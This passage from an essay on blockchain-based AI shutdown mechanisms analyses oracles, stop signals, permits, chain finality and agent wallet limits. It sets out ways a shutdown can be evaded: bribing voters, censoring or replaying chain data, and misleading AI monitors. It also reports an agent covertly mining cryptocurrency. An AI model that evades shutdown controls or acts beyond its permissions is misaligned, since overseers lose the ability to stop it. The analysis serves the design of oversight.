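Honest reporters can also pass on a number that somebody has manipulated at its source. According to OODA Loop, the analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that hackers took $386.2 million from financial contracts on blockchains in 41 such attacks in 2022. An attacker buys enough of a rarely traded token to drive up its price, then exchanges the overpriced tokens for something more stable. The money for the purchase often comes from a *flash loan*, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) examined 181 attacks and accidents in blockchain finance between April 2018 and April 2022, which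 cost at least $3.24 billion. Attacks on price oracles were the most frequent type, at 15 per cent of incidents, though few academic papers had dealt with them.

Chainlink, which runs a network of price oracles, points out that an oracle can work correctly while someone manipulates the market it reads. The usage that a computing meter measures can be manipulated too. An operator who wants to stay below the limit can move half of the job to a building without a meter, and a competitor who wants the AI switched off can flood it with requests until its total exceeds the limit. Even five accurate meters would not prevent this, because they would all correctly report the manipulated usage.

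### Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

Designers can also try to take people out of the measurement. A meter with a secure enclave can send an attestation with each reading, which proves that the approved program produced it. People must still trust the chip's maker, the enclave's resistance to physical attack, and whatever feeds the enclave its data. Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, propose using such hardware at the source of price data. In experiments, their method cut the price distortion caused by attacks from 55.56 per cent to under 5 per cent. An attested program can check a price by comparing several markets, but it has no similar way to detect that an electrician has connected the meter to only half of the racks.

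A *cryptographic proof of computation* removes the need to trust a chip. The operator runs a known program on some data and produces a short mathematical proof that the program gave the stated result. The contract can verify the proof without rerunning the program. For example, if the program scans a model's activity log for signs of deception and returns a score, the proof shows only that the program gave that score for that log. The log could still be incomplete, and a high score might not mean deception. Producing the proof also takes much more computing than running the program, which matters if the program is a large AI model.

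Chainscore Labs, which sells blockchain development and security audits, acknowledges that cryptographic proofs protect data in transmission but cannot guarantee that the data were correct to begin with.

### A claim that stands unless somebody disputes it

Neither a meter nor a proof can decide whether a model is deceptive, so for questions of that sort blockchain designers have turned to votes. The best-known example is UMA, the oracle that settles Polymarket's bets. Its procedure is *optimistic*, meaning that the contract accepts a claim unless someone objects:

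1. Anyone may propose an answer by putting down a deposit, $750 on a typical Polymarket question.
2. The answer stands if nobody disputes it within a set period, between two hours and two days.
3. Anyone may dispute it by putting down an equal deposit.
4. Holders of UMA's token who have locked up, or *staked*, their tokens then vote in secret. An answer wins with 65 per cent of the staked tokens.
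5. Stakers who voted for a losing answer, or did not vote, forfeit some of their tokens to the majority.

A vote takes 48 to 96 hours, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If nobody objects, the procedure proves only that no one thought the claim was worth risking a deposit to dispute, while a vote proves that the owners of 65 per cent of the stake backed an answer. Relying on the procedure therefore means trusting that somebody is watching, that the voters can see the evidence, and that the largest holders want the correct answer to prevail.

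The waiting periods create a dilemma when the oracle is used to stop an AI. If the AI keeps running during a dispute, its operator can deposit $750 to dispute an emergency report and gain two to four days. Stopping the AI during disputes would prevent this, but anyone with $750 could then halt it for just as long. A larger deposit discourages frivolous reports, but an employee who has seen something alarming may not be able to afford it.

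Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. Voters decided that the proposal had come too early in 54 per cent of them, that the answer was yes in 25 per cent and that it was no in 19 per cent. The other 2 per cent ended as unknown. Many of these disputes were therefore about whether an event had happened yet. An oracle for AI emergencies would often face that question, since the best time to stop a dangerous system is before it has done anything conclusive.

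### Two disputed votes in 2025

In March 2025, a Polymarket question with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No agreement existed, but CoinDesk (2025) reported that the probability of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March. Someone had proposed "yes", someone else had disputed it, and the vote upheld it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the result to one large holder of UMA tokens who cast many votes for "yes". Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome had gone against its users' expectations but did not refund them.

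The second dispute, in July, was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports $242 million in trading, at a time when the total value of all UMA tokens was $95 million. Trading volume counts a bet again each time it changes hands, so less than $242 million was at stake at the end. The market first settled on "yes", but after nine days and several disputes it ended at "no". The ten largest voters held tokens equal to about 30 per cent of those cast in an average vote. Critics accused them of voting to protect their own bets. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, replied that "there is no evidence of manipulation of UMA", and The Defiant also found no proof of it.

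The suit question is the more instructive of the two for AI shutdown, because it went badly without anyone needing to cheat. A menswear expert said the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one. Liu and colleagues propose that a trusted reviewer should be able to take money from voters who back an objectively wrong answer. They admit this makes no sense when a question has no single right answer. Whether a model that withheld information was "deceiving its operators" could easily be such a question.

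A few people can also control the votes on such questions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reports that five wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of UMA votes and thirteen controlled over 65 per cent, enough to carry any decision. This concentration is higher than The Defiant's figure suggests, perhaps because the two count participation differently. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) warns that low turnout has a similar effect. Blocking a shutdown takes fewer votes than approving one, because with a 65 per cent requirement anyone who controls just over 35 per cent can prevent a decision. The five largest wallets could therefore have kept an AI running if the contract waited for a verdict.

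### The price of a false report

The usual test for an oracle of this sort is economic: corrupting it must cost more than the corruption brings in. UMA accepts in its documentation that anyone can corrupt any on-chain oracle for a price, and so the designers try to make the price too high. *STAKESURE* (2024), a paper on blockchains that rely on staked money, states the condition as

cost of corruption > profit from corruption

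where the cost is the least an attacker could pay and the profit is the most he could make, including gains outside the system.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a required stake. Let W be the total stake behind a vote, α the fraction that an attacker needs in order to control it, and π the most he can gain. If he forfeits the stake he uses, an attack costs at least αW, so it cannot pay when

W ≥ π / α

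With α = 0.65 and a possible gain of $10 million, the voters must have at least $15.4 million at risk. The paper applies the formula to 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions, using the money still bet on each one as the possible gain. UMA's entire available stake was too small for 24 of them. The other 99 per cent passed, so ordinary bets can usually meet the condition.

But the calculation assumes that a corrupt majority loses its stake. Under UMA's rules, the majority's answer counts as the right one, so honest voters in the minority are penalized instead. UMA relies on the market to deter corruption. Withdrawing staked tokens takes a week, and the argument is that news of a corrupt vote would lower their price by then. Liu and colleagues object that this penalty has no fixed relation to what voters could gain by corrupting any particular vote.

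Bribing voters is cheaper than buying tokens, and it can even cost nothing, as in what Vitalik Buterin called the *P + epsilon attack*. Suppose a voter earns $10 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises $11 to everyone who votes for the false answer, payable only if the true answer wins. A false vote then earns $11 instead of $10 if the others vote truthfully, and $10 instead of nothing if they vote falsely, so voting falsely pays better either way. If everyone does it, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing.

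UMA lists a variation of this attack among its known issues and concedes that its economic guarantee may not hold against the attack. Voters have to believe the briber's promise, and the briber can make it credible by locking the money in a smart contract, possibly on another blockchain. *Better Incentives for Proof-of-Work* (2022) considers the same kind of bribery aimed at the computers that maintain a blockchain, and concludes that no blockchain that anyone can join can be safe from it.

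Bets already have these problems. An AI shutdown adds another, because nobody can calculate π, the gain from corrupting the vote. A bettor who corrupts a vote can win at most what other people have staked on the question, and the blockchain records that sum. An AI company that prevents a shutdown keeps its income and market position, neither of which appears in the contract. If a model earns $20 million a day and a blocked vote delays its shutdown by four days, blocking the vote is worth $80 million. Blocking takes 35 per cent of the stake, so the total stake would have to be at least $229 million ($80 million / 0.35) to make blocking unprofitable. That is more than twice what all UMA tokens were worth during the suit dispute. If the company could keep the model running for a year, the figure would be about $21 billion.

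Other parties' gains are even harder to estimate. A rival company might profit from a wrongful trigger, as might an investor who has bet against the operator's shares. A government might want another country's AI to stop, or its own to continue. An AI trying to avoid shutdown may value money only as a means. It could pay bribes with stolen funds, and losing a deposit made with such funds would not deter it.

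Punishment after the event also does less good for AI shutdown than for betting. When a bet settles wrongly, the forfeited stake can compensate the people who lost. In Liu and colleagues' proposed system, the reviewer penalises corrupt voters but doesn't reverse their decision. After a missed shutdown, the AI would have kept running.

*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023), which studies attacks on blockchains themselves, finds that economic forces are not enough to deter the largest bribes but leaves open that other forces may prevent them in practice. For a shutdown oracle, the obvious other forces are law and reputation. A named inspector who signs a false report can lose her licence or go to prison, risks that an anonymous token holder does not face.

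### When most alarms are false

Even an uncorrupted oracle will make mistakes, and they matter more than one might expect because emergencies are rare. In a hypothetical example, a monitor reports once a day on each AI system it watches. It catches 99 per cent of emergencies and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of ordinary days. One emergency occurs in every 10,000 *system-days*, where a system-day is one system running for one day.

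Suppose there are 100 emergencies in a million system-days, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 ordinary days, so only 99 of its roughly 1,099 alarms are real. If a contract ordered a shutdown at every alarm, about 91 per cent of the shutdowns would be wrongful, even though the monitor is right on 99.9 per cent of days.

| Ordinary days wrongly flagged | False alarms a year among 1,000 systems | Share of alarms that are real |
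|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,650 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 365 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 36 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 4 | 91% |

Catching more emergencies barely increases the share of alarms that are real. Raising the catch rate from 99 to 100 per cent leaves that share at 9 per cent, while cutting false alarms to a tenth of their original number raises it to half.

Even though few alarms are real, halting at every one is the better policy on average if a real emergency does more than about ten times the harm of a wrongful stop. Some AI emergencies could do far more harm than that. But a company with 1,000 systems would have a false stop every day and a justified one about every ten days, and its engineers would soon look for a way around the switch. They could more easily tolerate an automatic pause that people review within hours, but a permanent shutdown based on one alarm is hard to defend.

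A second monitor would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Requiring both to raise an alarm would then reduce false alarms from one in 1,000 ordinary days to one in a million, and about 99 per cent of joint alarms would be real. However, monitors tend to flag the same unusual but harmless behaviour. If the second repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, only about half of joint alarms are real.

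Detectors can do well with rare events when the evidence is exact. *DeFiRanger* (2021) describes a program that searched about 351 million Ethereum transactions for price manipulation. It flagged 524, and its developers confirmed 432 of them (82 per cent) by hand, which leaves about one false flag per 3.8 million transactions. Most of the false flags were ordinary trades that exploited price differences between markets. The program had a complete public record to search and a definite pattern of trades to look for, while a monitor looking for deception by an AI has neither. The 82 per cent figure also doesn't measure how many attacks the program missed. Not knowing the miss rate is the more serious problem for an AI monitor, since developers can estimate its catch rate only from emergencies they have already recognised or staged.

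### An AI as the oracle

Any oracle for judged triggers will probably include an AI, because millions of lines of model output are too much for people to read. Omohundro expected this in 2014. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes language models as a middle layer between automatic data feeds and human votes. The models would interpret rules written in ordinary language, check dates and give reasons, while people would still decide the ambiguous cases.

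Using one AI to decide when another must stop is circular, because people then have to trust the monitoring AI to report honestly. If they could already be sure that it does, they would have solved for the monitor the same problem that made them want a switch for the first AI. Otherwise, the monitor needs to be monitored too. A committee of AIs doesn't solve this if its members are copies of one model or learned from similar data, because they may all miss the same thing. The watched AI can also write text designed to mislead the monitor, which has to read it.

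An AI monitor can be easier to trust than the system it watches if it is a small model with one narrow task, no internet access and no say over its own future. Engineers can test such a model on thousands of known cases. But a monitor simple enough for people to understand fully will probably miss subtle deception, and one that can detect it is itself hard to check. This is a reason to let an AI monitor raise an alarm or order a short pause but leave permanent shutdown to people, who should also check random samples of the cases the monitor passed as harmless.

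### The case for decentralised oracles

Chainscore Labs' *The Cost of Not Having a Kill Switch* argues that only decentralised oracle networks can be trusted to turn off AI agents. A single company or official who controls the switch is a target for bribes and threats, whereas a network acts only when enough independent operators agree, and it leaves a public record. The article also argues that human keyholders are too slow, because collecting five signatures from nine people takes hours or days, while an AI trading on a blockchain can lose everything in seconds. It suggests paying watchers for correct alarms and fining them for false ones.

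Most of the people who make this case have a commercial interest in it. Chainscore Labs offers to build and audit such systems. Chainlink predicts in its 2021 white paper "an increasingly expansive role for oracle networks", and several of the paper's authors worked for Chainlink Labs or advised it. UMA advertises in *The Economics of Truth* (2025) that 98.6 per cent of its answers went undisputed. Even so, the worry about a single official is sound, and a network of independent meters addresses it well when the trigger is a measured quantity.

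The argument from speed is weaker. The keyholders in Elem and Talmon's study typically needed about half an hour. Oracle networks report prices quickly, but UMA, which Chainscore Labs recommends as a model for rewarding watchers, takes two to four days to judge a disputed fact. Speed does matter for some thefts. Zhou and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the attacks in their sample took more than one transaction and so left time for a rescue, and the rest left none. An AI that trades on a blockchain may well need an automatic brake for such cases, triggered by a measured quantity such as the amount of money leaving an account.

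Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 UMA proposals, or 1 per cent. This low rate reflects how many questions on Polymarket are easy, and an undisputed answer can still be wrong. A report that a valuable AI must be shut down would be disputed almost every time, because its operator would have strong reasons to object. The voters would also find the report hard to check. Liu and colleagues assume that anyone can find the answer from public evidence, at an average cost of between 20 cents and $4. But the evidence about a company's model is on the company's own computers, and examining it may take specialists weeks.

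Fines for false alarms look worse when real emergencies are rare. If only 9 per cent of alarms are real, a watcher who passes one on will be wrong ten times out of eleven. Unless the reward for reporting a real emergency is more than ten times the fine for a false alarm, she does better to keep quiet. An article by Chainscore Labs gives Chainlink a "historical false positive rate" of 0.01 per cent, without citing a source or saying which alarms it counted. Even if the figure were right, half of all alarms in the example above would be false. The article recommends that an oracle control the switch, but also calls the oracle "the single point of failure" for AI agents.

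The more careful designs for hard questions ultimately rely on someone everyone has to trust. Liu and colleagues send contested votes to a higher reviewer. *SoK* (2025) describes a design that lets an administrator's account overrule a defective vote. Polymarket can use such a person sparingly, which saves her from having to settle thousands of bets. A shutdown contract might need her only once in several years. If its designers trust her to say whether an AI is deceiving its operators, she could sign the shutdown order herself.

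## From the chain to the machine: stop signals, permits and delay

When a shutdown contract changes its state to "must stop", only an entry in a record changes. The contract cannot send a message or open a circuit breaker. It also cannot keep to a schedule, because its code runs only when somebody sends it a *transaction*, a signed request to the blockchain. A program outside the blockchain therefore has to read the contract's state and pass it on to the enforcer. In the data centre example, a small program did this by checking the chain every few minutes. Designers also have to decide what the machine does when no message arrives.

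### Stop signals and permits

With a stop signal, the AI runs until an order reaches it:

1. The program asks a *node*, a computer that keeps a copy of the blockchain, for the contract's current state.
2. If the state is "may run", the program does nothing and asks again a few minutes later.
3. If the state is "must stop", it alerts the enforcer.
4. If the node doesn't answer, the program does nothing, and the AI keeps running.

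With a permit to run, silence has the opposite effect. Somebody has to sign the permits, and an Ethereum contract cannot do so, because signing takes a secret key and anyone can read whatever the contract stores. The *issuer* is therefore a server that reads the contract, or a group of keyholders who approve each permit themselves:

1. The machine sends the issuer a request containing a new random number.
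2. The issuer looks up the contract's state.
3. If the state is "may run", the issuer signs a permit that repeats the random number and sets a duration.
4. The machine checks the signature and the number, then starts a timer.
5. If the timer runs out before another permit arrives, the machine stops.

The random number serves the same purpose as the serial number on an oracle's reading. The timer has to be somewhere the operator cannot access, since slowing it down would make every permit last longer.

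If somebody cuts the connection to the chain, a machine waiting for a stop signal keeps running, while one that needs permits stops when its current permit expires. But with permits, an honest operator also loses the AI if the connection fails by accident, and an attacker who takes the permit issuer offline can stop every machine that depends on it.

### How long a stop signal takes

The delay between a dangerous event and the enforcer's alert is a sum:

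delay = detection + report and dispute + entry into a block + finality + wait for the next check

Ethereum divides time into 12-second *slots*, each with room for one block. Thiery (2023), in *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality*, found that transactions waited a median of 6.65 seconds to get into a block in normal conditions. A block becomes final when nobody can remove it without destroying at least a third of all staked ether, as the Ethereum website's *Single slot finality* explains. Finality takes much longer because it depends on the votes of *validators*, computers whose owners have staked ether for the right to propose blocks and vote on them. Each validator votes once in an *epoch* of 32 slots (6.4 minutes), and finality takes two epochs, or 12.8 minutes. A typical transaction arrives partway through an epoch, so *All You Need to Know About One-Round Finality* adds half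 an epoch of waiting and puts the average at about 16 minutes.

The upgrades of 2026 have not changed these times. According to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026), the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, was still on test networks in late November and had no date for the main network. Its two main features change how the network builds and processes blocks, not how fast it finalises them. A plan to shorten slots to 10 seconds would cut average finality to about 13 minutes, but Coin Insider's *Ethlabs Wants Ethereum to Put AI and Quantum Defenses Ahead of Speed* reports that its backers now aim for shorter slots in 2028. Jones (2026), in *Ethereum’s Four-Minute Finality Plan Could Cut Settlement Costs*, describes a proposal to cut finality to four minutes by separating the votes that choose the newest block from those that finalise it.

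The table applies the current times to three ways of ordering a shutdown. The first column covers an undisputed report to an optimistic oracle with a two-hour dispute window. It needs two transactions, one to make the report and one to make the contract act on it after the window closes. The second column uses the half hour that keyholders typically needed in Elem and Talmon's study. In the third, a meter signs a reading that takes the total past the limit. The program checks the chain every five minutes, which adds an average delay of two and a half minutes.

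| Stage after detection | Undisputed report | Keyholders' order | Meter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 2 hours | 30 minutes | none |
| Entry into a block | 14 seconds | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Finality | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Next check | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| **Total** | **2 h 19 min** | **49 min** | **19 min** |

With the minimum finality time of 12.8 minutes, the totals fall to 2 hours 16 minutes, 45 minutes and 15 minutes. If somebody disputes the report, UMA's vote adds two to four days. Detection time is extra and has no upper limit, because a model may deceive its operators for months.

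Four-minute finality would take only 9 per cent off the undisputed report's delay, but it would cut the meter's from 19 minutes to 7. The meter's delay could be shorter still without any change to Ethereum, because a machine doesn't have to wait for finality before it pauses. People usually wait because somebody might reverse a payment after the goods have gone. If the network discards a pause order, the AI has lost only a few minutes of work. It would make sense for the machine to pause as soon as the order appears in a block, and to wait for finality before restarting or doing anything irreversible. The meter's order would then take effect in under three minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the program's next check.

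### How long a permit should last

A permit's worst case comes when the issuer signs one just before it learns of an emergency. The AI can then run for the permit's whole duration. Machines can renew early, so that a short outage does no harm, but this doesn't change the worst case:

| Permit lasts | Machine renews every | Longest run after a refusal | Outage it always outlasts |
|---|---|---|---|
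| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 50 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 1 week | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days |

The last two columns rise together. If permits are renewed every r, each must last at least L + r to outlast an outage of length L. A dangerous AI can then run for L + r after the issuer has refused to renew its permit. Buterin's weekly signatures are at the long end of this range.

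The time needed to reach a decision adds to the delay. If the issuer waits for an undisputed report to become final, a system with an hourly permit can keep running for about 3 hours 16 minutes after detection, and one with a weekly permit for seven days and two hours. An issuer could refuse renewals as soon as a report arrives, but it would risk acting on frivolous reports.

If keyholders must approve each permit themselves, they can stop an AI by doing nothing, but it will also stop by accident when too few of them can be reached. Under the 5-of-9 rule in the earlier example, that would happen at about one renewal in 1,100. If each permit needs one successful round of signing, hourly permits would lapse by accident about eight times a year, daily ones once in three years, and weekly ones once in 22 years. Keyholders would not sign hourly permits by hand around the clock, so they would automate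 their signatures, and an automatic signature shows only that a server is working.

A server that reads the contract avoids the staffing problem but becomes a target. A flood of traffic or a fire in its building would stop machines in hospitals and laboratories that have nothing to do with the emergency. A thief who stole its key could sign permits for an AI that ought to be off. Requiring each machine to have permits from any two of three independent issuers reduces both risks. One stolen key is then not enough to keep an AI running, and if each issuer is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, two or more are unavailable only about 0.03 per cent of the time.

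A machine can also combine the two designs by using daily permits and checking for a stop signal in every slot. It would then stop within minutes of an order if the connection works, and within 24 hours if somebody cuts it. Outages of less than 23 hours would not stop it. That seems to me better than either design alone, but an adversary will cut the connection, and in that case only the 24-hour limit would apply.

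### When the chain stops

Ethereum cannot finalise a block without the votes of two thirds of the stake. On 11 and 12 May 2023 the votes fell short twice. *Mainnet postmortems*, incident reports by the developers of the widely used node program Prysm, trace both failures to votes that referred to old blocks. The votes were valid, but checking them forced Prysm and some other programs to recompute past states of the chain repeatedly until the machines ran out of resources. At the worst point, validators with only 30.7 per cent of the stake were voting.

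According to Thiery, the two incidents lasted about 25 and 64 minutes. The chain kept adding blocks, but in the second incident the median epoch was missing nearly half of them, and the median wait for a transaction to enter a block rose to 12.4 seconds. A stop order would therefore have been on the chain within seconds but might not have become final for more than an hour. A machine that pauses on an unfinalised order would have stopped soon after the order appeared, while one that waits for finality would have kept running until the network recovered.

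On 4 December 2025 another Prysm bug cut participation to 75 per cent, and 18.5 per cent of slots had no block during the incident. The chain kept finalising blocks, which the developers credit to the variety of node programs on the network. A bug in a program with more than a third of the stake would have interrupted finality.

Validators with a third of the stake can also block finality on purpose. The researchers cited above for the 16-minute average want to raise the voting requirement, perhaps to 80 per cent, so that a smaller minority can halt finality in response to censorship or a critical bug. This may be good for Ethereum, but it would let a fifth of the stake delay any stop order that a machine won't obey until it is final. According to the Ethereum developers Sigma Prime, the network responds to four epochs without finality by penalising validators who fail to vote, and the penalties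 grow until it forces them out.

Some chains stop altogether. Validators of Cosmos Hub, the central chain of the Cosmos network, halted it twice in autumn 2026. In September an attacker spent $20,199 on voting tokens and passed a malicious proposal on Neutron, a neighbouring chain. Cosmos Hub's validators stopped producing blocks to trap what the attacker had moved there, and the chain was offline for over a day, according to Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*. The second halt began on 30 November and lasted about 12 hours, as BTC-ECHO's *Erneuter Stillstand bei Cosmos* reports, to fix a flaw that nobody had yet exploited. Cosmos Labs, the company behind the software, had asked all validators to stop, according to a validator operator's notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Figment* (2026). The company would publish the repaired software only after validators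 with at least 67 per cent of the voting power had stopped, and the chain would restart eight hours after publication.

These were sensible decisions for a chain that carries money, but they would prevent anyone from recording an order in a shutdown contract for half a day or more. A stop signal would then fail unless the machine also accepted signed orders from another channel. The decisions also show that even if no single party can stop a contract, the validators may together halt the chain it runs on when a company asks. Such an agreement is harder to arrange on Ethereum, which has more validators than any other blockchain.

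Permits stop the machine during a halt if the issuer refuses to sign without a recent block. A careless issuer might keep signing based on the last recorded state, "may run". With a careful issuer, hourly permits renewed every ten minutes would have outlasted the first Ethereum failure but not the second. Daily permits would have outlasted the 12-hour Cosmos halt but not the longer one, and weekly permits would have outlasted all four. None of these incidents involved a dangerous AI, so any resulting stop would have been wrongful.

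### Orders that block producers leave out

A stop order can be kept off the chain even when the chain is working. Validators on Ethereum rarely assemble their own blocks and instead get them from specialised *builders*. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* found that outside builders supplied about 90 per cent of blocks just before the December 2025 incident. A few builders dominate the business. An AI company could pay them to leave out any transaction addressed to its shutdown contract, or a court could order them to.

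Leaving the order out of most blocks delays it only briefly, because it needs to get into just one. The software vendor Ethernal writes that at the peak, more than 70 per cent of Ethereum's blocks came through intermediaries that filtered out certain transactions. If each block has a 30 per cent chance of including the order, the average wait is 3.3 slots, or 40 seconds. Even if every outside builder refused the order, one block in ten would come from a validator that builds its own, and the wait would average two minutes. A censor has to control almost every block to cause a long delay. At 99 per cent, the average wait is 20 minutes.

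The planned remedy is to take the choice away from the builders. Thiery, D'Amato and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7805*, propose *fork-choice enforced inclusion lists*, or FOCIL:

1. In every slot, the network picks 16 validators at random.
2. Each broadcasts a list of pending transactions that it has seen, up to 8 kilobytes long.
3. Whoever builds the next block has to include the listed transactions.
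4. The other validators check the block against the lists they received in time, and vote for it only if it complies.

An order gets onto a list if just one of the 16 committee members is willing to include it. If only 10 per cent of validators are willing, there is an 18.5 per cent chance that a committee has no willing member, so the order would normally get through within a slot or two. Members receive no payment for this, and the design relies on their goodwill.

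*Hegotá Headliner Proposal* claims that FOCIL gets every valid transaction onto the chain within a bounded time, but the specification lets a builder leave out a listed transaction if the block has no room for it. An operator could try to keep blocks full by flooding the network with high-fee transactions, though this gets expensive and the keyholders can raise their own fee. FOCIL also fails if a majority of the voting validators refuse to accept any block that contains the order.

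It is too early to count on FOCIL, which is still a draft proposal. *focil-devnet-0 spec* set 31 August 2026 as the target for its first test network. In August, The Block's *Vitalik Buterin puts privacy and quantum resistance front and center* (2026) listed FOCIL as a headline feature of Hegotá, the Ethereum upgrade after Glamsterdam. By late November, The Block reports, developers were debating, but had not decided, whether to drop FOCIL and focus on protecting Ethereum from quantum computers.

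Permits help against censorship only if each renewal requires something new on the chain, such as a fresh approval. An issuer that signs whenever the contract's state is "may run" will keep signing if a censor suppresses the order that would change the state. When each renewal needs an approval, a censor cannot keep the AI running, because the AI stops if an approval doesn't arrive. A competitor could then censor the approvals to shut the AI down, but short-lived censorship would fail because an approval, like a stop order, needs to get into only one block.

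### A false or outdated chain

The program at the data centre receives only what its node sends it. Many programs use rented access to somebody else's node, and an operator who controls the building's network can redirect the program to their own node, which could send back "may run".

The program can protect itself against invented answers by checking the validators' signatures, but this does not protect it against old ones. If the contract changed to "must stop" on Tuesday, the operator can replay Monday's blocks, whose signatures are genuine. The program has to detect that the newest block is a day old, and someone must decide in advance what it does then. If it lets the machine keep running, the operator has defeated the stop signal. If it stops the machine, the design has become a permit system, in which the latest finalised block is the permit to run and the validators issue it.

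Permits with random numbers can't be replayed, because Monday's permit doesn't contain Tuesday's number. But the issuer must read the true chain, and signatures from two thirds of the stake don't quite guarantee that it does. Prysm's developers warn that a bug in a node program used by more than two thirds of the network could finalise an invalid chain. They estimated that the most popular program, Lighthouse, had possibly more than 56 per cent of the network in December 2025. An issuer can run two different node programs and refuse to sign a permit when their results differ. A machine with a stop signal can also run two programs, but this helps only if it stops when the results differ.

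### Two branches, two answers

In April 2026 a bug split Litecoin, a currency whose computers compete to add blocks, as Bitcoin's do. Computers running outdated software accepted a block containing counterfeit coins, and updated ones rejected it. Protos' *Litecoin had to eat its own insults about Solana’s downtime* reports that the two branches competed for about three hours before the updated branch won and the network erased 13 blocks from the other. Litecoin has no finality votes, so its users treat a transaction as settled once enough blocks follow it. A machine that waited for six blocks before obeying a restart order could still have restarted on an order that the network later erased. If it had paused at once on a stop order from either branch, it would have lost at most a few hours of work.

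A branch can also be permanent, as in Ethereum's split after The DAO hack. The shutdown contract then exists on both chains, with the same code and the same keys. If the keyholders send their order to only one chain, the contract's state is "must stop" there and "may run" on the other, and each state is valid under its own chain's rules. An operator who can choose which chain the program reads will choose the one that lets it run. Permits move that choice to the issuer, but if several issuers follow different branches, the operator can get a permit from one that follows the branch without the stop order.

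Both designs need a rule, written beforehand, for a lasting split in the blockchain. The cautious rule lets the machine run only while the contract permits it on every branch the machine recognises. Somebody must also limit which branches it recognises, because anyone can copy a blockchain, start their own branch and order a shutdown there.

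## AI agents that hold money and permissions on a blockchain

A machine outside the blockchain has to read a contract's decision from the chain, and delays, outages or false copies of the chain can interfere. When an AI agent pays its bills from a wallet on the blockchain, its payments pass through a contract that can block them, so the same program makes the decision and enforces it. The contract can block only what passes through it, which is the agent's money and any powers the agent holds over other contracts. It can't directly stop the AI model, which runs on a computer outside the blockchain.

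### How a wallet refuses its own agent

An ordinary Ethereum account obeys one secret key, and whoever has the key can spend everything. A *smart-contract wallet* is a contract that holds money and applies its own rules about who may spend it. The owner keeps a main key that can change the rules and gives the agent a weaker one. A *guardian*, who may be the owner or a group with a keyholder threshold, can pause the wallet. Each payment the agent requests then has to pass a series of checks:

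```
pay(token, amount, recipient):

if the wallet is PAUSED:                        refuse
if the agent's key has not signed:              refuse
if the agent's permission has expired:          refuse
if recipient is not on the allowed list:        refuse
if spent today + amount > daily allowance:      refuse
otherwise:     add amount to spent today, and pay
```

Suppose the allowance is $300 a day and the agent has spent $250 when it tries to pay a hosting company $60. The company is on the allowed list, but the total would be $310, so the wallet rejects the payment. Every computer that maintains the chain runs the same checks, so the agent can't avoid them by sending its request to a different one. Once the guardian's pause is recorded in a block, the first check rejects every later payment.

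The rules can have gaps. An example in *CDP Wallet Policies*, a guide from the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, allows payments of up to 1 ether to anyone and up to 2 ether to addresses on an approved list. Under those rules alone, an agent could empty a wallet of 100 ether by making a hundred payments to strangers. A daily limit prevents this, but if it resets at midnight, the agent can spend two days' allowance in the few minutes around midnight.

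Pausing the wallet can also fail to stop withdrawals that the agent has already approved. Most tokens are contracts with their own lists of who may withdraw from whose balance. If the agent has approved a trading service, the service can still withdraw tokens without going through the wallet, so the guardian has to cancel that approval separately. Since 2025, an ordinary Ethereum account has also been able to use a smart-contract wallet's code, but the account's original key keeps full control, and an agent that gets hold of that key can bypass every limit in the code.

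*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes three incidents that give some idea of how well such limits work. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. A cap of $1,000 per payment would have blocked the transfer. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending him $100,000 in ether, which a list of approved recipients would probably have prevented. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. No wallet rule would have stopped it, because the agent was earning money rather than spending it.

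### What the current systems can revoke

The draft Ethereum standard *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines how an application asks a wallet for a limited permission. A second draft, *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024), defines how one account lets another use some of its powers through a contract called a delegation manager. When the two are used together, according to the wallet maker TokenPocket, the agent requests a permission, the user reviews and signs it, and the agent presents it to the delegation manager for each payment.

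The wallet program MetaMask supports both standards. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of a user who lets an application spend 10 USDC a day on ether for a month. (USDC is a *stablecoin*, a token meant to keep a constant value, here one dollar.) According to MetaMask, the account that uses the permission doesn't need to hold any tokens, so a thief who stole its key would get only the remaining allowance. The user can revoke the permission by disabling the delegation at the delegation manager. MetaMask also offers a permission that lets its holder cancel token approvals, for instance during an attack. This permission would suit a guardian well, because a thief could not use it to spend anything.

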